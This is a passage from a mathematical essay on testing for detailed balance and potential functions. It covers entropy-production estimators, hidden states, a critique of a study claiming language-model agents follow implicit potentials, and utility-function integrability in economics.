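4. Add two terms: $\sigma=-\operatorname{Tr}(D^{-1}\ddot C)+\langle s\cdot Ds\rangle$.

For the noisy spiral, the averaged correlation of each variable with itself is $De^{-t}\cos wt$. Its second derivative at zero is $D(1-w^2)$, so the first term is $2w^2-2$. Adding the second term, which is 2, gives $2w^2$, as expected. Without rotation, the correlation is a decaying exponential, which curves upwards, but fast rotation makes it curve downwards at zero, like a cosine.

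The estimate can be negative, so near equilibrium it can scatter evenly around zero. In the elongated trap with no circulation, a million recorded points gave a first term of $-1.04$, against a true value of $-1.2$. With $\Phi=2$, the first term was 3.84 against a true value of 3.6, but it varied by about 1.3 between fifths of the recording, which is large compared with the total entropy production of 4.8. With artificial measurement errors half as large as the typical fluctuations, the result barely changed, while the velocity method's estimate was too high by orders of magnitude.

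In high dimensions there are too many cells to fill, but the second term is never negative, so leaving it out still gives a lower bound. This bound was close to the true value in far-from-equilibrium simulations with up to 24 variables.

The method can detect rotation even from a single variable. If we record only $x$ from the noisy spiral, the two terms are $w^2-1$ and 1, and their sum is $w^2$, half of the true value. The recording of $x$ alone is statistically identical to its reverse, so the evidence for rotation depends on the assumption that $x$ belongs to a diffusion without momentum and with constant noise. Under detailed balance, the correlations of such a system can't curve downwards. The position of a mass on a spring can have correlations that do, even in equilibrium, so CYNAR could report circulation for a learner with momentum even if the learner has a potential. Stochastic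 gradient descent can violate the assumption of constant noise, since its noise may vary with the loss.

### Hidden states

*Coarse-graining* means observing only some of the variables, or lumping several states into one. Ehrich (2021), in *Tightest bound on hidden entropy production from partially observed dynamics*, shows why this cannot increase the irreversibility of a stationary recording. The log ratio for the full trajectory is the log ratio for the visible part plus the log ratio for the hidden part given the visible one. The average of the second term is a relative entropy, so it can't be negative. The argument requires that what the observer sees at each moment depends only on the state at that moment.

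An incomplete recording can hide all of the entropy production. Suppose an observer of the circling chain can't tell states 2 and 3 apart and records both as H. The recording then alternates between 1 and H, with independent random durations, so it is statistically the same forwards and backwards. Any comparison of forward and reversed recordings will give zero entropy production, although the true value is 0.21 nats per step.

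We can still use the durations of visits to H to test for detailed balance. Of these visits, 40% last one step, 31% last two and 13% last three. If the chain had detailed balance, the square of the two-step share could not exceed the product of the one-step and three-step shares, however many states H contained. Here the square is 0.096 and the product is 0.052, so we can rule out detailed balance if we assume that the hidden system is a Markov chain and that 1 is a single state of it.

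Ehrich uses the same assumption more systematically, by searching for the hidden chain that would generate the observed data with the least entropy production. In his example with four states, two of them hidden, the estimate from counting transitions was zero when no net current was visible. The estimate from the irreversibility of the whole recording was positive but sometimes less than a tenth of the true value, so he used the search to tighten the bound. Nitzan and colleagues apply a similar search to systems in continuous time. In their examples, matching the transition rates and average waiting times was enough to get close to the true value. But the search needs a model of how many hidden states there are and how they connect.

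Recording too rarely is also a form of coarse-graining. If we record only every second step of the circling chain, it appears to move clockwise with probability 0.21 and anticlockwise with probability 0.42, because two clockwise steps look like one anticlockwise step. The observer detects circulation but gets its direction wrong, and estimates the entropy production per original step at 0.07 instead of the true value of 0.21.

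### The dispute over waiting times

If no current is visible, the timing of moves may still reveal circulation. Martínez, Bisker and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents*, studied a network with two visible states, 1 and 2, and two hidden states that the observer records as a single state, H. At a certain driving force, trips from 1 through H to 2 are as frequent as trips from 2 through H to 1, so no current is visible. Under detailed balance, the two kinds of trip would be time reversals of each other, so their durations would have the same distribution. In this network the distributions differ, and the relative entropy between them gives a lower bound on the entropy production.

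In simulations with no visible current, the estimate of this bound was within 20% of its exact value after 100,000 steps. With a visible current, 10,000 steps were enough to get within 5%. These errors are relative to the bound, which may be far below the true entropy production.

The paper also presented a more general formula as its main result. For each visit to a state, the formula compares how long the system waits before moving on with how long it waits before moving back to the state it came from. *Comment on "Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents"* (Hartich and Godec, 2021) describes a system in equilibrium for which the formula gives a positive entropy production. A molecular motor moves on a grid, directly in the $y$-direction but through an invisible intermediate stage in the $x$-direction. While the motor is invisible, the record keeps showing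 its last visible position. All four directions are equally likely, but moves in the $x$-direction take longer, and the formula counts this difference as irreversibility. The Comment puts the entropy production at 1.5 per unit time, but that leaves out the probabilities of the moves. Including them gives about 0.38, while the true value is zero.

The error comes from how time in the invisible stage is assigned. In the forward record, this time counts towards the position the motor is leaving, but when the record is reversed, it counts towards the position the motor is entering. The reversed record therefore differs from what the observer would have recorded if the motion itself had run backwards. Since the record depends on the past as well as the present state, Ehrich's argument doesn't apply to it.

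Hartich and Godec accept that the version of the formula that also uses the previous state can work, and note that the original paper used only this version in its examples. Bisker, Martínez and colleagues (2024) published a formal reply to the Comment. The counterexample is simple enough to check by hand and shows that unequal waiting times alone don't prove broken detailed balance. The counterexample doesn't affect the network with the trips through H, because the hidden states have their own symbol in that record.

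A similar problem arises when an observer records events instead of states and can't distinguish some of them, as when a program logs two kinds of transition under one label. Ertel and Seifert (2024), in *An estimator of entropy production for partially accessible Markov networks*, show that the usual waiting-time estimate can then exceed the true entropy production, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound. They derive a corrected bound.

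### Systems that are still changing

All these estimators assume a stationary system, and a system that is still settling can look like one that is circulating. The relaxing cloud from earlier, which started at a distance of 1 from the minimum of $r^2/2$ with noise of strength 0.1, produced 5 nats of entropy on its way down. Over a recording of 10 time units, that averages to 0.5 nats per time unit, the same rate as for a stationary spiral with $w=0.5$.

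We can distinguish descent from rotation by discarding the beginning of the recording or comparing successive parts of it, because entropy production from descent fades while that from rotation continues at the same rate. We can also use only stretches that end in the state where they began, since the potential's contribution to the log ratio cancels over them.

Kolmogorov's criterion also works before a chain has settled, as we saw, but only if the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the recording. Suppose that we collect half of our departures from the sloped chain. Then the system changes so that state 2 takes over the role of state 1, state 3 that of state 2, and state 1 that of state 3, and we collect the other half. Both chains have detailed balance. If we pool equal numbers of departures from each state, however, the average probabilities are

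$$\begin{aligned}P_{12}&=0.375,&P_{23}&=0.25,&P_{31}&=0.375,\\P_{21}&=0.3125,&P_{32}&=0.5,&P_{13}&=0.3125.\end{aligned}$$

The product around the loop is 0.035 in one direction and 0.049 in the other, which gives an affinity of magnitude 0.33. Analysing the two halves separately will remove this false positive, but collecting more data won't.

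## The cycle test applied to language-model agents

We can restart an agent built on a language model from any state as often as we like, which makes it convenient for testing Kolmogorov's criterion. In *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how often several such agents moved from one state to another and found that the moves roughly satisfied detailed balance. They suggest that language models may work by implicitly learning potential functions instead of sets of rules and strategies, and that different models and prompts may share these potentials. The measurements support a weaker conclusion, because a generator whose output doesn't depend on its current state would pass the same test.

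### The two agents

In both agents, the state is a short piece of text. A program puts it into a prompt, asks a model for a new text of the same kind, and uses the answer as the next state. Any text the model writes before its answer doesn't count as a state.

The first agent's states are words whose letters add up to 100, with A worth 1 and Z worth 26. Given one such word, such as ATTITUDE, the model has to find another. Three models made about 20,000 generations each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and GPT-5 nano produced 645.

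The second agent looks for a formula that fits a set of data. The prompt describes the data and shows an earlier formula with feedback, and a language model proposes new ones. Song and colleagues ran the agent with ten language models and recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas.

### Fitting a potential by minimising an action

Let $P(g\mid f)$ be the probability that an agent in state $f$ produces $g$ next. Song and colleagues choose the potential $V$ that minimises a quantity they call the *action*, after a similar principle in physics. Up to a constant factor, it is

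$$S=\sum_{f,g}P(g\mid f)\,e^{-(V(f)-V(g))/2}.$$

A frequent move adds a lot to the action if it goes uphill and little if it goes downhill. For a single pair of states with the height difference $d=V(f)-V(g)$, the two moves between them contribute

$$P(g\mid f)\,e^{-d/2}+P(f\mid g)\,e^{d/2},$$

which is smallest at $d=\ln\big(P(g\mid f)/P(f\mid g)\big)$. This is the same height difference as in the proof of Kolmogorov's criterion. If detailed balance holds, one potential puts every pair at its minimum at once. Otherwise the fit is a compromise. For the circling chain, the compromise is a flat potential, although the log ratio between any two neighbours is $\ln2$. A fit therefore proves nothing by itself, and the evidence has to come from how well $V$ reproduces the log ratios.

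For the formula agent, the correlation $r$ between the log ratios and the fitted height differences was 0.92. Song and colleagues also calculated $r$ for several other agents and compared each value with two controls. In the first control, they redirected the recorded moves to targets chosen uniformly at random. In the second, they simulated the same number of moves from a generator built to satisfy detailed balance.

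| Agent | Pairs compared | $r$ | Random targets | Simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words whose sum is divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
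| Random strings (GPT-5 nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the model receives a string of random integers and predicts the next one, and the program uses that prediction to seed a new random string. Song and colleagues conclude from the low correlations that detailed balance isn't trivial and may fail when the states have no meaning for the model.

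They also tested loops directly, without the fitted potential. They found triplets of states with recorded moves in both directions between every pair, 140 in the word task and 620 in the formula task. The forward and backward products agreed within the estimated errors.

Finally, they searched for an explicit potential function for the formula agent, one that computes a height from features of a formula's text such as its complexity. Of 9,769 different moves with an estimated probability above 5%, 69.56% went downhill on this function, 25.83% went uphill and the rest stayed level. The 5% threshold is lenient because every move from a formula with fewer than 20 recorded departures passes it, even a move that occurred only once. Song and colleagues also note that the models tend to choose formulas with a low potential even when these don't fit the data better. So the potential is not simply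 the objective that the agent's designers gave it.

### Loops that never enter the test

Most of the recorded moves have no recorded reverse: 18,935 of the 21,697 different moves in the formula task (87%), and 8,805 of the 9,473 that GPT-5 nano made in the word task (93%). The correlations and triplets exclude these one-way moves, but they can form loops, which are the strongest violations of detailed balance. GPT-5 nano's data must contain such loops, because 630 of its 645 words belong to a single group in which recorded moves lead from every word to every other, so each one-way move within the group lies on a closed path.

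Most of these one-way moves are probably not evidence against a potential function. The majority occurred only once, so their reverses may be possible but rare. Song and colleagues used the number of departures to calculate an upper limit on the probability of each unobserved reverse, and they report that the fitted potential mostly respects these limits. A few strong one-way loops could still go unnoticed among thousands of pairs. The data are public, so anyone could search them for loops made of frequent one-way moves.

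The cycle test could not have failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the observed transitions formed no loops to check. Claude moved in both directions between ATTITUDE and each of PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE, but never directly between any two of the last three. The published heights of 4.7, 4.8 and 6.4 above ATTITUDE therefore just restate the three measured ratios.

Even where loops exist, the counts are small. A recorded move occurred 2.3 times on average in the formula task and 2.1 times in GPT-5 nano's word task. If every move in a triplet occurred twice, the standard error of the triplet's affinity would be about 1.7, so an affinity as large as the circling chain's, 2.08, could not be reliably distinguished from sampling noise.

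The agreement also gets worse where the data are better. When Song and colleagues kept only pairs of formulas with at least 50 departures each, about 600 pairs, $r$ fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The average squared deviation from the fit, in units of its expected error, rose from about 0.85 to about 1.2. They attribute this to a slight mismatch between the overall fit and the well-sampled formulas. But if the pairs were independent, chance would typically move the average squared deviation by only 0.06, so the rise could also be real circulation that is starting to become detectable with better data.

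### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation near 1 can occur with strong circulation if the potential is steep. Suppose three states have heights 0, 3 and 6. Going round the loop from the top, detailed balance would require log ratios of 3, 3 and $-6$. Adding $\ln2$ to each, as in the circling chain, gives 3.69, 3.69 and $-5.31$. If the passages between the states are otherwise equally easy, minimising the action still gives the heights 0, 3 and 6. The correlation, counting each pair in both directions, is 0.99. But the affinity of the loop is 2.08, the same as that of the circling chain, which has no potential.

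The measured correlations are also consistent with some circulation. In the formula task, the fitted potential accounts for 85% of the variance of the log ratios ($0.92^2$), compared with 94% in the simulation with detailed balance. For GPT-5 nano's words, the figures are 59% and 81%. Song and colleagues interpret the gap as a departure from detailed balance.

Another problem is that the potential is fitted to the same moves it is then compared with. It has an adjustable height for each state, and GPT-5 nano's word task has more states than pairs to compare. One-way moves also constrain the heights, but wherever the two-way pairs form no loop, some potential matches them perfectly. The control with random targets doesn't measure this effect well, because it breaks up most of the two-way pairs. A fairer test would delete all moves between two states, fit $V$ to the rest, and use it to predict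 the deleted pair's ratio. This prediction can succeed only if the loops through that pair are consistent.

### A generator that ignores its input

Even if all these problems were solved, passing the test would not show that an agent was heading towards something. The following derivation of this result does not come from Song and colleagues or any other work cited here.

Let a generator ignore its input and produce each output $g$ with a fixed probability $q(g)$, so that $P(g\mid f)=q(g)$. For the loop $a\to b\to c\to a$, the forward and backward products are

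$$q(b)\,q(c)\,q(a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(c)\,q(b)\,q(a).$$

The forward and backward products of transition probabilities around the loop contain the same factors, and the same is true for any longer loop, so the generator satisfies Kolmogorov's criterion exactly. Its potential is $V=-\ln q$. The generator is equally likely to produce a given word from any start. If we start it from a rare word, the next word will probably be more common, which looks like descent even though the starting word had no effect on it.

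A generator that ignores its input except to avoid repeating it also passes the cycle test. If it draws $g$ with probability $q(g)$ and redraws whenever it would repeat its input $f$, then $P(g\mid f)=q(g)/(1-q(f))$ for $g\ne f$. The product of these probabilities around a loop is the same in both directions, because it has the same numerators and denominators. Song and colleagues' estimates for the formula agent leave out moves from a state to itself, so they would have this form for any generator that ignores its input.

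The control with simulated detailed balance is close to such a generator. It samples from the recorded targets $g$ of $f$ with weights proportional to $e^{V(f)-V(g)}$. The factor $e^{V(f)}$ is the same for every target, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. The input therefore determines which targets are available but not their relative weights. This generator has no goal, yet it scores 0.97 in the formula task and 0.90 in the word task, higher than the real agents.

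Claude answered PERSONAL with ATTITUDE all 3,500 times. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues started 100 ten-step runs from different words, including nonsense such as ZZXX. Claude reached ATTITUDE in 89 runs and Gemini in 99. They see this convergence as evidence of a real potential landscape, but a strong preference for one word would also produce it.

The models' answers still depend somewhat on their input. Claude answered BUZZY with TURKEY in 1,254 of 3,527 attempts, but never gave that answer to PERSONAL. The cycle test can't detect this dependence because Claude never moved from TURKEY back to BUZZY.

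The random strings may fail for the opposite reason. The model's prediction depends on the string, and the program turns each prediction into an unrelated new string, so the output depends arbitrarily on the input. A model that ignored its input would have passed even on those strings. The difference in results between meaningful and meaningless states therefore doesn't show that the agents with meaningful states pursue a goal.

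A control could show how much of the result comes from the popularity of certain outputs. We would shuffle the recorded outputs between prompts, keeping the number of departures from each state and the number of times each output appears, and repeat the analysis. This would need no new generations. If the shuffled data gave a similar potential that predicted the real log ratios equally well, the potential would reflect little more than which outputs are popular. None of the published controls does this. The closest uses random targets, but it makes all targets equally popular. A more direct test would be to leave the previous word out of the prompt, measure $q$, and check whether $\ln\big(q(g)/q(f)\big)$ predicts the log ratios without any fitting.

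Testing whether the potential reflects a goal would also require changing the goal while keeping the states the same. For example, one could ask for the most obscure word that adds up to 100 and see whether the potential changes accordingly.

Whether a model passes the cycle test also depends on the task. In Song and colleagues' word and number tasks, the model has to give another member of the same set, a relation that works equally well in both directions. Suppose we instead show a model a move in rock-paper-scissors and ask for the move that beats it. A model that answers correctly goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, never in the reverse order. Following the instructions would therefore make it fail Kolmogorov's criterion completely, so detailed balance can't be a general property of how language models generate text.

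### Related measurements

No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments, with the same models or newer ones. An earlier study with a similar set-up, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The paraphrases soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings, so each version resembled the one two steps earlier. The alternation continued even when the researchers switched between four different models.

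Such an alternation is a cycle in the everyday sense, but with only two states it can't violate detailed balance. Wang and colleagues also found that going back a step became almost as predictable as going forward, as expected in a reversible system. They attribute the alternation to paraphrasing being invertible, since a text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. They also found it in other invertible tasks, including translation back and forth.

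Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, looked for irreversibility within a single text by comparing the probability that a model generates the text with the probability that it generates the text reversed. Reversing the tokens (words or pieces of words) mostly destroys the grammar, so he also reversed the order of whole sentences. With both GPT-2 and the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, the difference tended to be greater for stories in which one event leads to the next than for lists of unrelated facts. This doesn't conflict with Song and colleagues' findings, because each answer can be much less probable in reverse even if the model moves between answers equally often in both directions.

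Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, disputes what such a difference means for texts that the scoring model didn't write. He scored all 24 sentence orders of each four-sentence text. The original order usually scored high even for the lists of facts, and only 8% to 15% of its distance from the middle of the 24 scores was associated with the causal label.

Taguchi's appendix contains an exact cycle test on small transformers. The states are sequences of six symbols, each with four possible values, which gives 4,096 states. At each step, the program picks a random position and redraws its symbol from the model's probabilities given the other five. Because he computed the full table of transition probabilities, the entropy production has no sampling error.

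An autoregressive model, which predicts each symbol from the ones before it, assigns a single probability to every whole sequence. If the program derives the redrawing probabilities from these, detailed balance holds automatically, and the measured entropy production was zero up to rounding. A masked model predicts a missing symbol directly from all the others, so its predictions for different positions may be inconsistent. The masked models produced between 0.006 and 0.026 nats of entropy per step, although their training data came from a system with consistent probabilities. As with the score networks, this circulation is an error of the model. Taguchi points out that the autoregressive model's zero shows only that its probabilities are consistent with each other, and a model with random weights would also score zero.

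## Tests on choices: is there a utility function, and whose?

Economists ask whether a person's choices increase a single function of what she owns, called a *utility function*, which is a potential with the sign reversed. Choices carry less information than motion, because accepting a trade shows which way someone wants to move but not how strongly. Tests on choices therefore can't use the magnitude of the field, and zero curl is no longer the right condition. It also matters whose utility function economists test. When they tested households, single people passed and many couples failed.

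### Direction without size

A *bundle* is a list of the amounts of each good that someone owns. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, describes a consumer by a field $g$, whose components are the values she places on a little more of each good. She accepts a small trade $v$, a list of what she gains and gives up, if $g\cdot v>0$. If she values a loaf twice as much as an apple, she will part with an apple for anything more than half a loaf. Only the ratio of the values matters, so multiplying $g$ by a positive function changes none of her decisions. (A smooth field also assumes that she wants either a trade or its reverse unless she is exactly indifferent, which a committee whose members have vetoes may not.)

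Her choices therefore have a utility function $u$ if

$$\lambda g=\nabla u$$

for some positive function $\lambda$ of the bundle. Such a $\lambda$ is an *integrating factor*.

Suppose she has $x$ apples and $y$ loaves, and $g=(y,2x)$. The curl is $2-1=1$, so $g$ is not a gradient field. But multiplying it by $y$ gives $(y^2,2xy)$, which is the gradient of $xy^2$. She always accepts small trades that raise $xy^2$ and refuses those that lower it. Dividing $g$ by $xy$ instead gives the gradient of $\ln x+2\ln y$. This is the logarithm of $xy^2$, so both functions rank all bundles the same way, and we could not distinguish them by observing choices between bundles.

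A field can have circulation but no harmful cycle. On an anticlockwise trip round the square with corners $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,2)$, the four sides contribute 1, 4, $-2$ and $-2$ to the circulation, for a total of 1. But she would refuse to walk the last two sides, where $xy^2$ falls from 8 to 4 and then to 1. The total is positive only because the first two contributions outweigh the last two, and the sizes of all four depend on the arbitrary scale of $g$.

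Local preferences have a utility function if their field is conservative, since a conservative field has the integrating factor 1. The converse is false, because the field $(y,2x)$ has a utility function but is not conservative. If we could observe how much utility each step brings, the rule for electric fields would apply, and a utility function would exist if and only if the field were conservative, but we can't infer those amounts from accepted trades.

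### A consumer who trades in circles

With three goods, an integrating factor may not exist. If $\lambda g$ is a gradient, its curl is zero:

$$\nabla\lambda\times g+\lambda\,(\nabla\times g)=0.$$

Take the dot product with $g$. The first term vanishes because $\nabla\lambda\times g$ is perpendicular to $g$, and what remains is

$$g\cdot(\nabla\times g)=0.$$

So the curl may be non-zero as long as it is perpendicular to the field. If $g$ is smooth, this condition is also sufficient near any bundle where $g$ is not zero, by a theorem of Frobenius. The condition always holds in two dimensions, because the curl of a field in the plane is perpendicular to the plane.

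Now let $g=(y,z,x)$, so that the consumer values the first good according to how much she has of the second, the second according to the third, and the third according to the first. The curl is $(-1,-1,-1)$ and $g\cdot(\nabla\times g)=-(x+y+z)$, which is negative for every bundle. She has no utility function, and a short series of trades makes this visible:

| Bundle $(x,y,z)$ | Her values | Gives up one unit of | Receives one unit of |
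|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | $z$ | $y$ |
| (1, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | $z$ | $x$ |
| (2, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | $y$ | $x$ |
| (3, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | $y$ | $z$ |
| (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 3) | $x$ | $z$ |
| (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2) | $x$ | $y$ |

In each trade, she gives up a good she values at 1 for one she values at 3. Her values change as she trades, but the exchange remains attractive until the whole unit has changed hands. After six trades she is back at $(1,2,3)$. Since every trade left her better off by her own valuation, she would also have accepted slightly worse terms, and a trader could have kept a little of each payment. Hosoya recounts that Paul Samuelson called a consumer with such preferences "easily cheated".

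*Ville's axiom* is the condition that no such cycle exists, meaning no closed path along which every small step is an accepted trade. A consumer with a utility function $u$ satisfies it, because $u$ would otherwise have to rise all the way round the path and end at its starting value. Hosoya proves the converse, that a consumer who satisfies the axiom has a utility function, if no good is ever unwanted and $g$ is smooth enough.

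The condition on wants matters because the rotation $(-y,x)$ satisfies $g\cdot(\nabla\times g)=0$, as every field in the plane does, yet someone with these preferences would accept every step of an endless anticlockwise walk. The hole in the region is again the cause. Dividing the rotation by $r^2$ gives the field $G$ from earlier, whose potential exists locally but not all the way round the origin. Hosoya's results rule this out when both goods are always wanted, so a consumer who trades only two such goods always has a utility function. The circling consumer above would therefore pass any test that held one of her three goods fixed.

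For $n$ goods, the existence of an integrating factor amounts to $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ independent equations at each bundle, compared with $n(n-1)/2$ for zero curl. With three goods, that is one equation instead of three, but it is still a severe restriction. Hosoya shows that with three or more goods, the fields that satisfy Ville's axiom are *nowhere dense*, so any field that satisfies it has others arbitrarily close that do not. Measurements with errors therefore cannot confirm the axiom exactly, and a test needs a tolerance, as it did for nearly symmetric Jacobians.

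Cyclic trades can also keep a consumer from reaching the bundle she is looking for. Suppose all three prices are 1 and her income is 6. She stops trading when her values are proportional to the prices, which happens at $(2,2,2)$. If she always moves in the direction that improves her bundle fastest without changing its cost, she spirals into $(2,2,2)$, with an inward pull of $\tfrac12$ and a turning rate of $\sqrt3/2$. But the six trades in the table also leave the cost unchanged, and they take her around $(2,2,2)$ forever. Hosoya proves that every method of gradual improvement leads a consumer to her stopping point exactly when she satisfies Ville's axiom and a second axiom, which excludes a different kind of inconsistency.

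### Symmetry in demand

Economists rarely see small trades. They see what people buy at given prices and income, so they need a version of the test for a *demand function* $\xi(p,m)$, which gives the bundle bought at prices $p$ with income $m$. The *Slutsky matrix* has the entries

$$\sigma_{ij}=\frac{\partial\xi_i}{\partial p_j}+\xi_j\frac{\partial\xi_i}{\partial m}.$$

Suppose the price of good $j$ rises by a cent, and the consumer receives $\xi_j$ cents, just enough to afford her old bundle. Then $\sigma_{ij}$ is the resulting change in her demand for good $i$. Without the compensation, her demand would also change because the higher price makes her poorer.

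To see why the matrix should be symmetric, let $e(p)$ be the smallest income with which she can reach some fixed level of utility. If the price of good $i$ rises slightly, she needs more income in proportion to the amount she buys, so $\partial e/\partial p_i=\xi_i(p,e(p))$. Differentiating again with respect to $p_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2e}{\partial p_j\,\partial p_i}=\frac{\partial\xi_i}{\partial p_j}+\frac{\partial\xi_i}{\partial m}\,\xi_j=\sigma_{ij},$$

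and the order of differentiation makes no difference. So the compensated demands form a gradient field after all, in the space of prices instead of goods, and the required income is its potential.

The circling consumer buys

$$\xi=\frac{m}{p_1p_2+p_2p_3+p_3p_1}\,(p_3,\ p_1,\ p_2).$$

At prices of 1 and an income of 6, this gives $\sigma_{12}=-\tfrac23$ and $\sigma_{21}=\tfrac43$. After compensation, a higher price for the second good lowers her demand for the first, but a higher price for the first good raises her demand for the second.

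The *Antonelli matrix* serves the same purpose but uses quantities instead of prices. Its entries use values measured in units of one reference good. The entry for goods $i$ and $j$ is the change in the consumer's value of $i$ when she receives a little more of $j$ and gives up the amount of the reference good she thinks it is worth. With $z$ as the reference, the circling consumer's off-diagonal entries are $1/x$ and $-(y+z)/x^2$. Their difference is $(x+y+z)/x^2$, which is never zero and equals $-g\cdot(\nabla\times g)$ divided by the square of her value for $z$.

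Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, proved that a no-cycle condition of Ville's type is equivalent to the symmetry of these matrices of price responses. They point out that a cycle of trades has an obvious meaning for a shopper, whereas a symmetric matrix does not. But researchers can estimate the matrices from ordinary purchases, without offering anyone a cycle of trades.

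When the test succeeds, one can also recover the utility function. Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, works through a family of examples that includes the consumer with $g=(y,2x)$. She always spends a third of her income on apples. Fix the price of loaves at 1 and let $p$ be the price of apples. The income $\mu$ that she needs to stay equally well off then satisfies

$$\frac{d\mu}{dp}=\frac{\mu}{3p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mu=Kp^{1/3}.$$

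The constant $K$ is higher for better bundles, so it can serve as the utility. She buys $(x,y)$ when her income is $3y/2$ and apples cost $y/(2x)$. Putting these into $K=\mu/p^{1/3}$ gives a multiple of $x^{1/3}y^{2/3}$, which is the cube root of $xy^2$.

### A utility function at its lowest point

Hurwicz and Richter warn that a consumer without cycles may still violate the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, a consumer who buys bundle $A$ when she could have afforded a different bundle $B$ never buys $B$ when she could have afforded $A$.

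For example, the field $g=(x,y)$ is the gradient of $(x^2+y^2)/2$, so it can't have cycles. Suppose a consumer buys the bundle at which her values $g$ are proportional to the prices. At prices of 1 and 1 with an income of 40, she buys $(20,20)$. At prices of 1 and 2 with an income of 65, she buys $(13,26)$. But she could have bought $(13,26)$ for 39 on the first occasion and $(20,20)$ for 60 on the second, so each purchase contradicts the other.

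She has a utility function, but she buys the bundle that minimizes it along the budget line. With 40 to spend at equal prices, she buys $(20,20)$, which gives a utility of 400, when $(40,0)$ would give 800. Her Slutsky matrix is symmetric but has the wrong sign, since a compensated price rise makes her buy more of the good whose price rose. Hurwicz and Uzawa's theorem, as Border presents it, rules out such cases by requiring the matrix to be symmetric and *negative semidefinite*, which means that compensated demand never moves in the same direction as prices. If a buyer's matrix meets this requirement, and some further conditions hold, chiefly that she spends her whole income, then she buys the best affordable bundle for some utility function.

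Either the symmetry or the sign condition on the matrix can fail while the other holds. Near $(2,2,2)$, the circling consumer's compensated demand for each good falls when its price rises, as it should, and she fails only the symmetry condition, which is why her choices cycle.

### When people don't always choose the same

Most people don't make the same choice every time, so an experimenter may only learn that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ in 70% of trials. A common model gives each option a positive weight $w$ and assumes

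$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{w_a}{w_a+w_b}.$$

The logarithm of the weight acts as a utility. The odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are $w_a/w_b$, so the weights cancel round any cycle of three options:

$$P_{ab}P_{bc}P_{ca}=P_{ba}P_{cb}P_{ac},$$

where $P_{ab}$ is short for the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$. This *product rule* is Kolmogorov's criterion with choice probabilities in place of transition probabilities. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$ in 70% of trials, the odds are $7/3$ each time. The odds of $a$ against $c$ must then be $49/9$, so $a$ has to beat $c$ in 84.5% of trials.

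Choice frequencies can measure the size of a utility difference, which single choices cannot, but only under an assumption about how the randomness arises. Suppose the person compares two utilities with a normally distributed error. The same two 70% preferences then imply that she chooses $a$ over $c$ in 85.3% of trials instead of 84.5%. She has a utility function but violates the product rule, though it would take around 35,000 trials per pair to notice. If the model allows any increasing relation between utility differences and choice probabilities, as long as it is the same for all pairs, $a$ only has to beat $c$ in more than 70% of trials. A consistent ranking requires only more than 50%. An observed 75% would therefore refute the weights model but not the ranking.

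The product rule can also fail because two people share the choice. Suppose a fair coin decides which partner in a couple picks. One partner prefers $a$ to $b$ in 90% of trials and is indifferent between $b$ and $c$. The other is indifferent between $a$ and $b$ and prefers $b$ to $c$ in 90% of trials. If each partner obeys the product rule, each picks $a$ over $c$ in 90% of trials. The couple then chooses $a$ over $b$ in 70% of trials, $b$ over $c$ in 70%, and $a$ over $c$ in 90%. These combined choices violate the product rule, although they still rank the options consistently.

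### Couples and singles in Canada

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what demand should look like when two people with different utility functions share a budget. They assumed only that the outcome is *efficient*, meaning that no other way of spending the money would make one partner better off without making the other worse off.

We can derive their result in a few lines. An efficient couple acts as if it maximised a weighted sum $U_1+\mu U_2$, where the weight $\mu$ reflects the second partner's power. If $\mu$ never changed, this sum would be an ordinary utility function and the couple's Slutsky matrix would be symmetric. But power may depend on prices and income, for example because these affect how well each partner would manage alone. When the price of good $j$ rises with compensation, demand for good $i$ then changes for two reasons:

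$$\sigma_{ij}=\sigma^{\text{fixed}}_{ij}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial\xi_i}{\partial\mu}}_{u_i}\ \underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial p_j}+\xi_j\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial m}\right)}_{v_j}.$$

The first term is the symmetric matrix we would get if power were constant. The second is the product of a column $u$, which gives the effect of power on purchases, and a row $v$, which gives the effect of prices on power. A matrix of this form has *rank one*, so the couple's matrix is "symmetric plus rank one". For a household with $k$ members, the matrix is symmetric plus a matrix of rank $k-1$, because there are $k-1$ relative weights.

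The rank-one form can be tested only with at least five goods. Demand doesn't change when all prices and income rise by the same percentage, which makes one row and column redundant. For $n$ goods, symmetry then imposes $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ equations, and the freedom in $u$ and $v$ reduces this to $(n-3)(n-4)/2$ for the rank-one form. With four goods, any demand function that fits the budget satisfies the rank-one form. With ten goods, there are 36 equations for symmetry and 21 for the rank-one form.

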